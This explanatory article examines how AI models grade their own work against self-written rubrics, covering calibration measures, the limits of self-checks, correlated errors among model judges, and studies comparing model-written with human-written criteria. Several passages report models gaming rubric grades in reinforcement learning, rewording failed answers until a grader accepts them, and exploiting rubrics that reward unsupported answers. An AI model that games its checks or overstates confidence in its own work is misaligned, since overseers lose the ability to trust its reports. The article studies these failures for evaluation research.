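# How AI models assess their own work against criteria they wrote, and how far their confidence can be trusted

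## What does it mean for a model to check its own work against criteria it wrote?

In self-assessment, a language model judges its own work, often against criteria it also wrote. Suppose a manager asks a model for a report on whether her firm should lease or buy its delivery vans. The model first writes a five-item checklist: the report should compare total costs, give a source for every figure, cover maintenance, answer the main objection to its recommendation, and stay under 2,000 words. It then writes the report, checks it against the list, marks all five items as met, and adds that it is 95% sure the report is sound.

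Suppose the lease prices in the report are two years out of date. All five ticks may still be correct, because no item on the list covers the age of the figures. Or suppose one figure has no source and the model ticked the second item anyway. Then the list was good enough, but the model marked its work incorrectly. In both cases the manager sees the same five ticks and the same 95% confidence, which the model stated without using any rule to derive it from the ticks.

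### Who writes, who sets the criteria and who grades

Any assessment has three roles. The answer author produces the work, the criteria author decides what the work has to satisfy, and the grader compares the work with the criteria and gives a verdict. When one model holds all three roles, as in the van example, this is called full self-assessment, and the checklist is a set of self-written criteria. Checking whether the verdict is right requires ground truth, which is a reference verdict from a source independent of the grader. For the van report, that source might be an accountant who reworks the sums from current quotes. For a program, it is often a set of tests hidden from the model that wrote the program.

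Different parties can also fill these roles. In HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, people wrote the 48,562 criteria, one model answers, and another model can grade the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses HealthBench and two other benchmarks to study what happens when a model grades its own answers against criteria that others wrote. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave a model the description of a task, such as summarising an article, and had it write a handful of criteria and then score texts against them. The texts came from existing datasets, so the model wrote the criteria and did the grading but had not written the texts.

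A coding agent, a model that edits and runs files on a computer, may write a program and then write the tests for it. The agent has then written both the answer and the criteria, and the computer does the grading by running the tests. The computer applies each test exactly as written, so any leniency must come from the tests or from the agent's report of the results.

These differences limit what an experiment on one arrangement can show about another. A model that grades its own answers leniently against a doctor's criteria might do worse with criteria it wrote itself, since the misunderstanding that caused an error in the answer can also affect the criteria. For example, a model that doesn't know lease prices have changed has little reason to write a criterion about the date of its figures. But the model might instead do better with its own criteria, if models tend to write criteria they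 are good at checking. The experiment with the doctor's criteria can't show which is true.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. Developers use them mostly because they lack ground truth. For example, no program can settle whether a medical answer is good. Pombal and colleagues distinguish three formats.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers can sway the choice, so Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and recorded a tie when the two runs produced different winners. In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. This avoids the problem of order but doesn't settle what a 7 means, so two judges may use it differently. The third format uses a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge usually answers one by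 one with yes or no. (Pombal and colleagues use the word for a single criterion.) A rubric can give its criteria different weights, and some criteria in HealthBench are negative, so an answer loses points by meeting them.

The manager's model used a rubric, which is the natural format for self-assessment because there is usually no second draft to compare with the first. How reliably the model's judgments can be verified depends on the criterion. IFEval, one of the benchmarks in Pombal and colleagues' study, consists of instructions such as "no commas", and a short program can check whether an answer follows them. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the researchers turned each of its private tests into a yes-or-no criterion. HealthBench has no such mechanical check, so they used the majority vote of five language models as their reference. They call this reference imperfect,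 and it is plainly weaker than a mechanical check because five models can share a mistake.

A verdict split into yes-or-no parts still requires judgement, and the result can depend on how many parts the judge sees at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether an AI response broke a rule, once with the rule alone and once with the rule inside a larger set. One response called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. When verdicts differed, the judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and every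 model in the study became less consistent as the number of rules grew. A judge that checks a long list in one pass may therefore tick different items than it would if it checked each one separately. The comparison is between verdicts from the same judge, so it does not establish that the stricter one was right.

### Where self-assessment is in use

At least one large developer already uses the practice routinely in software. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, summarises Anthropic's account of how the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, reviews changes to the product. Claude writes about 90% of the code and runs the tests. Another instance of Claude, which hasn't seen the earlier conversation, then reads the change. More instances of Claude look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes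 the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

That is evidence for the process, although a count of reversals includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The blogger's own logs are evidence against it. In 51 cases a second, different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it reported a serious bug. One developer's logs are weak evidence, and the second model could also be wrong, so the 29 cases are a more reliable measure of how often the two models disagreed than of how often the code was wrong.

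A model can also assess its own work while producing a single answer. It can write a draft, criticise it and revise it, sometimes over several rounds, before the user sees anything. The model may then never write out its criteria, and the points it raises in its critique serve as the checklist.

Grades can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Pombal and colleagues cite several projects from 2025 that use rubric grades as the reward, and Siro and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues in which language models produce reward signals during training. A wrong tick has a wider effect here than in the van report, because training reinforces whatever earned it. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model learning from its own grades can enter a feedback loop,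 in which it gets better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

### An index that models rated

A model's verdicts can also become a public statistic. Anthropic's September 2026 page *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to place the work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI acts with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February,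 and did none of it at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, but both Mint and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, credit the scale to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Claude and Anthropic's staff are therefore the answer authors, Epoch AI is the criteria author, and Anthropic's models are the grader, so the index is not full self-assessment. The ratings also cover only who did the work, not how good it was, so a model that overrates the quality of its own output would not necessarily overstate its share of the labour.

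Still, readers have no ground truth to check the 26% figure against. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges include the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The company also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

The public cannot always check an outside grader's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the related question of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had extensive access and could publish its broad conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

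### What the 95% means and how to measure it

The manager's model stated its confidence in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this stated confidence from two other signals. The first is the model's internal probability for the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The second is its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. These signals can indicate different levels of confidence, and a user normally sees only the text.

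Calibration is the match between confidence and results. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 95% confidence, 95% are right. This is a property of many answers, so a single report given with 95% confidence can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A model is overconfident if its average stated confidence exceeds its actual accuracy. Measuring calibration or overconfidence requires a stated confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. That judgment is easy for a sum but hard for a report on vans, because someone has to reduce how sound the report is to a yes or a no.

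An example with ten answers illustrates the three usual measures. A model gets six of ten questions right. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two are right.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the answers are grouped into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. In the 90% bin the accuracy is 80%, a gap of 0.10, and in the 60% bin it is 40%, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where zero is best. The result can change with the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in a wide bin can cancel out.

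The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the score for the ten answers is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that gave 50% confidence every time would score 0.25.

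AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two are tied in 10. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

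Suppose two more models answer the same questions and get the same six right. One states 60% confidence every time, while the other states 99% on each right answer and 95% on each wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1 |

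(The 0.39 treats 99% and 95% as separate bins.) The model that always states 60% has a perfect calibration error, but its confidences don't help identify its four mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stating the overall accuracy every time pushes the error towards zero. The model in the last row is poorly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly, so anyone who accepted only those above 97% would get all six right ones and no wrong ones. But choosing 97% as the cut-off requires ground truth, and a reader who takes the numbers at face value will trust four wrong answers at 95% each. AUROC does not measure this overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the confidences. The Brier score penalises both faults to some degree, and penalises the inflated confidences most.

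Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

The manager can test the five ticks the same way as the 95%. If her model ticks every item on every report it writes, good or bad, the ticks have an AUROC of 0.5 and give her no information about this report. How much a pass should reassure her therefore depends on the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the check accepts.

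## How much should a passed self-check raise confidence?

A pass is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

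P(pass | right) is the share of right answers that pass, and P(pass | wrong), the false-pass rate, is the share of wrong answers that pass. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right, and its self-check passes 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 of the 700 right ones pass, as do 180 of the 300 wrong ones. So 665 of the 845 passing answers are right, and a pass should raise confidence from 70% to about 79%. Odds give the same result. The odds before the check are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Multiplying them gives odds of about 3.69, which is a probability of about 79%.

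If this model claims 95% confidence after a pass, as the manager's model did with the van report, its confidence is 16 points too high. It's easy to confuse the share of right answers that pass, which is 95%, with the share of passing answers that are right. If the false-pass rate were 10%, only 30 wrong answers would pass, and a pass would justify about 96% confidence.

The false-pass rate also limits how much a pass can raise confidence. Even if a check passes every right answer, a pass can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1 divided by the false-pass rate. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation, with no written criteria. They accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, so a pass could raise 70% confidence to 77% at most. In *Verus-SpecGym*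 (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents turned programming problems into formal specifications, precise logical statements of what a program must do. A language-model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that hidden tests exposed, so its pass could raise 70% confidence to about 90% at most.

A check's accuracy can hide the problem. The invented model's check gives the correct verdict on 785 of the 1,000 answers, but a check that passed every answer would be correct on 700, and the manager would learn nothing from it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of passing answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain is about nine points for the invented model's check and zero for a check that passes everything.

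### Two ways for a wrong answer to pass

A wrong answer can pass because no criterion covers its error, like the old lease prices in the van report, or because the grader excuses an error that a criterion does cover, like the figure with no source. Let m be the share of wrong answers whose error no criterion covers, and let l be the share of covered errors that the grader excuses. If each wrong answer has one decisive error, then

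false-pass rate = m + (1 − m) × l

In the invented example, m is 0.4 and l is 1/3, so the share of wrong answers that pass is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. Of the 300 wrong answers, 120 contain an error that no criterion covers, and they all pass. The other 180 contain a covered error, and the grader passes 60 of them anyway. The table shows what happens if the grading, the criteria, or both improve while right answers still pass 95% of the time.

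| | m | l | Wrong answers that pass, out of 300 | Confidence a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 0.4 | 1/3 | 180 | 79% |
| Perfect grading | 0.4 | 0 | 120 | 85% |
| Better criteria | 0.1 | 1/3 | 120 | 85% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0 | 30 | 96% |

The two improvements, each made alone, help equally only because of the numbers chosen. Neither would make the stated 95% correct, and even a perfect grader would still pass all 120 answers whose errors the checklist doesn't cover. The false-pass rate alone doesn't show which improvement is worth more. To find out, someone has to review each wrong answer that passed and decide whether any criterion should have caught it.

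*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that learn from rubric grades. A stronger grader gave less credit for unmet criteria, but training still pushed the model towards faults the rubric barely penalised, including long-winded answers and factual drift.

### How one misunderstanding can spoil the answer, the criteria and the grading

Both m and l describe only wrong answers, where something has already misled the model. In full self-assessment, the same thing can mislead it again when it writes the criteria and when it grades. The lease prices that the manager's model learned in training are out of date, so it writes no criterion about the date of its figures, which raises m. If the manager adds the criterion "all prices are current" herself, the model compares the report's prices with the ones it learned, finds that they match,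 and passes the item, which raises l. A model can therefore write sensible criteria and grade carefully on most of its work and still have a high false-pass rate, because its wrong answers cluster where its knowledge is faulty.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how a coding agent's program can pass the agent's own tests and still be wrong. The agent reads a specification, interprets it, and writes both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests agree with each other but contradict the specification. Sion and April distinguish this from a simpler fault, in which the agent understands the specification but tests only part of it.

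Sion and April's own experiment produced only the simpler fault. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote correct programs in all 15 runs, but its tests missed some of the bugs that the experiment planted in reference versions of the programs. Sion and April suggest that clear specifications and a strong model may have prevented misreadings. *TDD-Agent* (2026) comes closer to showing a misreading, because most of the programs that failed its hidden tests had passed the agent's own tests. The paper attributes this partly to a limited understanding of the task, which is plausible, but the same result would occur if the agent understood the task, made a coding mistake and never tested that part of the code.

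### What a second check adds

Suppose the invented model checks a passing answer a second time, and the answer passes again. If the two checks' errors were independent, the second pass would multiply the odds by 1.58 again and justify about 85% confidence. Ten passes would justify more than 99%.

But a second check with the same blind spot and leniency passes the same 665 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Any answer that passed once will pass again, whether it is right or wrong, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the justified confidence stays at 79%, however often the model repeats the check.

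In practice, a second check may fall between these cases. A fresh reading against the same checklist might catch some of the 60 errors the grader excused the first time. It can't catch the 120 the checklist leaves out, so no amount of regrading against that list can justify confidence above 85%.

Starting again from the question may not remove the blind spot either. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer contained the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions, had the model answer each question 15 more times, and picked out the cases where all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller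 models did, but about as many repeated errors. A method that looks for disagreement between attempts performed at about chance or worse on the repeated errors (AUROC 0.36 to 0.54).

Asking again within a single line of reasoning provides even weaker evidence. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines systems that ask a model for its current answer at several points while it works and stop it once the answers agree. Each answer builds on the reasoning behind the previous one, so agreement shows only that the conclusion has not changed. A majority vote across separate attempts can at least correct an error that occurs in just one of them.

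### What a pass means after revision

Often the model revises its answer until it passes the check, and the user sees only the final version. Every final answer has then passed, right or wrong, so P(pass | right) and P(pass | wrong) are both 1. The pass gives no information about which final answers are right, and any gain in accuracy has to come from the revisions.

In the invented example, 155 answers fail the first check, of which 35 are right and 120 are wrong. If the revisions correct 60 of the wrong answers and leave the right ones intact, 760 of the 1,000 final answers are right, or 76%. If the model only rewords the failed answers until the grader accepts them, the figure stays at 70%, but a manager who remembers the earlier calculation will believe it is 79%. If the rewording also makes the 35 right answers wrong, the figure falls to 66.5%. Even perfect revisions would reach only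 82%, because the 180 wrong answers that passed the first check are never revised.

Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds on each of their five datasets. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end but had been accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

The model can also discard a failed answer and write a new one from scratch. If each new attempt has the same 70% chance of being right, the share of final answers that are right approaches 79% as attempts increase, which is the same as the share of passing answers that are right. Lu and colleagues derived this limit and tested it on 144 pairs of answering and checking models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more.

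Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that more attempts cannot lower the chance that a given wrong answer passes, so accuracy is limited however much computing power is used. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when accepting a wrong answer was penalized. The calculation also assumes that a new attempt has a real chance of being different. If the model gets a question wrong in the same way every time, further attempts only give the grader more chances to accept the error.

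### How often different models make the same mistake

The manager could have a different model check the report. The benefit depends on how often the second model passes wrong answers that the first has already passed, and this rate can be far higher than its rate for wrong answers in general. Suppose the second model passes 95% of the right answers among the invented model's 845 passes and 80% of the wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the justified confidence from 79% to only 81%.

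Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On that test, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

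Models may also share errors because some wrong options are plausible, so these figures don't prove that similar training is the cause. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on a second opinion, because a shared error undermines the second check either way.

Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores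 to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Goel and colleagues say they have not established the cause of this correlation. They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

A panel's agreement can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and used the majority view of 100 people as ground truth. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent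 judges of the same accuracy. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two existing answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But a second judge has to be accurate as well as different. A mixed panel of eleven provided more independent evidence, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone.

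More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made the same error every time. This can be consistent with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% also covers questions that Llama got right. Tan and colleagues' questions also have far more possible wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do. So a different model often doesn't share the error, but when it also gets the question wrong, its error isn't fully independent of the first model's.

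Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains when the checking model came from a different family, and it wrongly accepted more solutions when they resembled its own. Sion and April found no benefit from using a different family. In their study, tests written by a fresh instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught about 95% of the planted faults, while tests written by GPT-5.5 caught about 85%. The study compared only these two models, so the gap may reflect their ability at the task rather than the effect of switching developers.

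### When checking is easier than producing

One argument for trusting self-checks is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. A model could therefore reject a bad grid even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general, on the grounds that writing an answer requires finding a whole chain of consistent steps, while grading it only requires confirming that each step follows.

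Lu and colleagues' results partly support this. Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, checks helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. But when a model checked its own answers, the gain was small on every kind of task, and the strongest models gained almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3, a recent family, and in 1% to 2% of those from two older families. If they are right, the model's initial accuracy already includes the benefit of a self-check, and the separate check is a repeat.

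Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares producing an answer to throwing a dart at a board. More right answers make the board bigger and easier to hit, but a checker has to know exactly where its edge is. The van report is closer to this than to a sudoku, since many different reports would be sound and there is no short procedure for recognising one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which checking had no advantage on a set of factual questions, but argues that this doesn't show the advantage is absent.

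A self-check is informative only if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones. A check that is easier than the original task still fails this condition if whatever caused the error also disables the check. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models this formally. For some errors, every checker of a given kind has the same blind spot, so none of them gives any signal about those errors, however well they detect others.

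If the manager's model added up the van costs wrongly, adding them again will probably reveal the mistake, because the model can still add correctly. Repeating the sum won't show that the lease prices are out of date, but checking them against the leasing company's current price list would.

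## How good are the criteria that models write?

A checklist can catch only the errors its items cover. Researchers can find out how much a model's criteria cover by comparing them with criteria people wrote for the same task. They can also give both lists to the same grader and count how often each leads to the right verdict.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 requests from existing datasets, each with two answers and a label showing which answer people preferred. The requests cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that are easy to misjudge. In some, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or has neater formatting or a more confident tone. In others, the request implies a requirement without stating it, or an answer reaches a plausible conclusion through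 faulty reasoning.

For each request, experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer. Two experts worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The rubrics included requirements that a request only implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

Seven judge models then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the request, and with the human rubric. Other systems had written the answers, so no judge graded its own work. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for four of the seven judges.

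| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than chance without a rubric, which can happen when the worse answer is often the more polished one. Writing its own rubric improved its accuracy by 19 points, but the other six models gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from writing theirs. Switching to the human rubric added 22 to 28 points more for every model. The judge and the grading procedure stayed the same, so this gap comes from the criteria.

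A smaller test with human graders supports this. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Using human rubrics instead of Gemini's raised accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while using human graders instead of Gemini raised it by only 7 to 9.

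The gap was widest on safety requests, which make up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs. Judges were right on 25.3% to 38.8% of these pairs with model-written rubrics, compared with 88.8% to 95.0% with human rubrics. One request was for sexualised content about a real person. The human rubric required a refusal, but the model's rubric required the requested details, so the refusal failed and the answer that complied passed.

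*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, argues that a poor rubric can be worse than none. That can happen on a single request, but in Zhang and colleagues' overall results, all seven judges did better with their own rubric than without one. Even on safety requests, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right only 33.8% of the time without a rubric, so its own rubrics mostly failed to correct a weakness it already had.

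### What the lists leave out

Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that at least one model-written criterion matches. Suppose an accountant writes five criteria for the van report: it should compare total costs, cover maintenance, use current prices, allow for the vans' resale value, and state the cost of ending a lease early. The model's checklist matches the first two, so its recall is 2/5, or 40%. Its other three items, on sources, objections and length, match none of the accountant's criteria, so 60% of the model's criteria are unmatched.

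Zhang and colleagues tested five published methods of generating rubrics against rubrics written by people. The methods recalled 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Three of the methods averaged more than 13 criteria per request, compared with four to six in most human rubrics, yet they still missed 46% to 60% of the human criteria.

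Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh because an unmatched criterion can still be sensible. For example, it is reasonable to ask for a source for every figure in the van report, even if the accountant didn't think of it. But some of the unmatched criteria are probably unnecessary. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones.

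Both measures also depend on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues required matching criteria to check the same thing at the same level of detail, and the model that did the matching agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written criteria with doctors' criteria from HealthBench. The overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. The 22-to-28-point gap in accuracy is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on matching criteria.

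Generating more rubrics for the same request didn't close that gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. A model that overlooks a requirement in one rubric will often overlook it in the next. Having the model refine its rubric over several rounds changed accuracy by about a point at most. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight.

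Sometimes the request leaves out information the model needs to choose the right criteria. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and model-written rubrics for grading students' short answers. In one dataset, the human rubric was mainly about how many scientific questions a student had posed and whether they varied, but the model's rubric emphasised depth of understanding. Both are reasonable ways to grade, and only someone who knew the purpose of the exercise could tell which one the teachers wanted. The manager's model has the same problem if she hasn't mentioned that the firm may move next year.

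### Two checklists that rewarded the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model's checklist reversed the correct verdict. In one, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that uses a different query language. The user wanted the code to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. One answer offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that handling every case wasn't feasible and proposed code for a limited set of queries.

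The human-written rubric required an answer to state that "all cases" was unrealistic, define which queries it supported, and implement those. The model's rubric required full coverage, along with a particular software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. Under the model's rubric, the misleading answer passed as a complete implementation and the honest one failed for being incomplete.

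In the other case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. If the 120,000 is a lump sum, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%, so the result depends heavily on the rate assumed. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The human rubric required an answer to notice the missing rate, avoid calculating from a guess, and ask the user. The model's rubric required correct arithmetic under the assumed rate, so the answer that assumed 3% passed, while the one that asked for the rate failed because it gave no number.

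In each case the model accepted the premise of the request and wrote criteria for fulfilling it. If it had also written the answer, it might well have accepted the same premise, and the misleading answer would then have met all of its criteria. This could happen even if the model didn't deliberately choose easy criteria.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this kind of failure on 150 requests that demanded a conclusion the supplied documents couldn't support. Eleven models each wrote a rubric from the request and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible, and a smaller model graded it alongside an honest answer. A rubric failed if an unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The failure rate was 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

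In one task, the prompt required a precise probability that a drug prevented an infection, but the documents reported no trials that tested this. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for answering 0%, although a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. The answer of 0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Newer models wrote more robust rubrics. On 45 of the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed 36% of the time, compared with 71% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Rubrics based on a reference statement of what the documents supported never failed on these tasks, so a rubric can be written to reward the honest answer. The answers tested were designed to exploit a rubric, and ordinary answers would probably exploit one less often. The failure rates also depend on which model judges whether an answer is unsupported. Three judge models gave rates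 of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores.

### Why consistent grading can still be wrong

A model that writes sensible criteria still has to apply them well. Siro and colleagues tested the two steps separately in the experiment described earlier, which they call GER-Eval. The models scored texts against their own criteria, each with a name, a description and a scoring scale, and against criteria written by people. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. The texts came from four datasets, covering casual dialogue, answers to user requests, summaries of news articles and summaries of biomedical papers.

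When models were given only a task description, 67% to 92% of each model's distinct criteria matched a human one, far more than in Zhang and colleagues' study. This is probably because the criteria applied to a whole dataset, so they were broad. The most common were relevance, coherence and accuracy, which almost anyone would list. A criterion for a single request has to be much more specific to count as a match.

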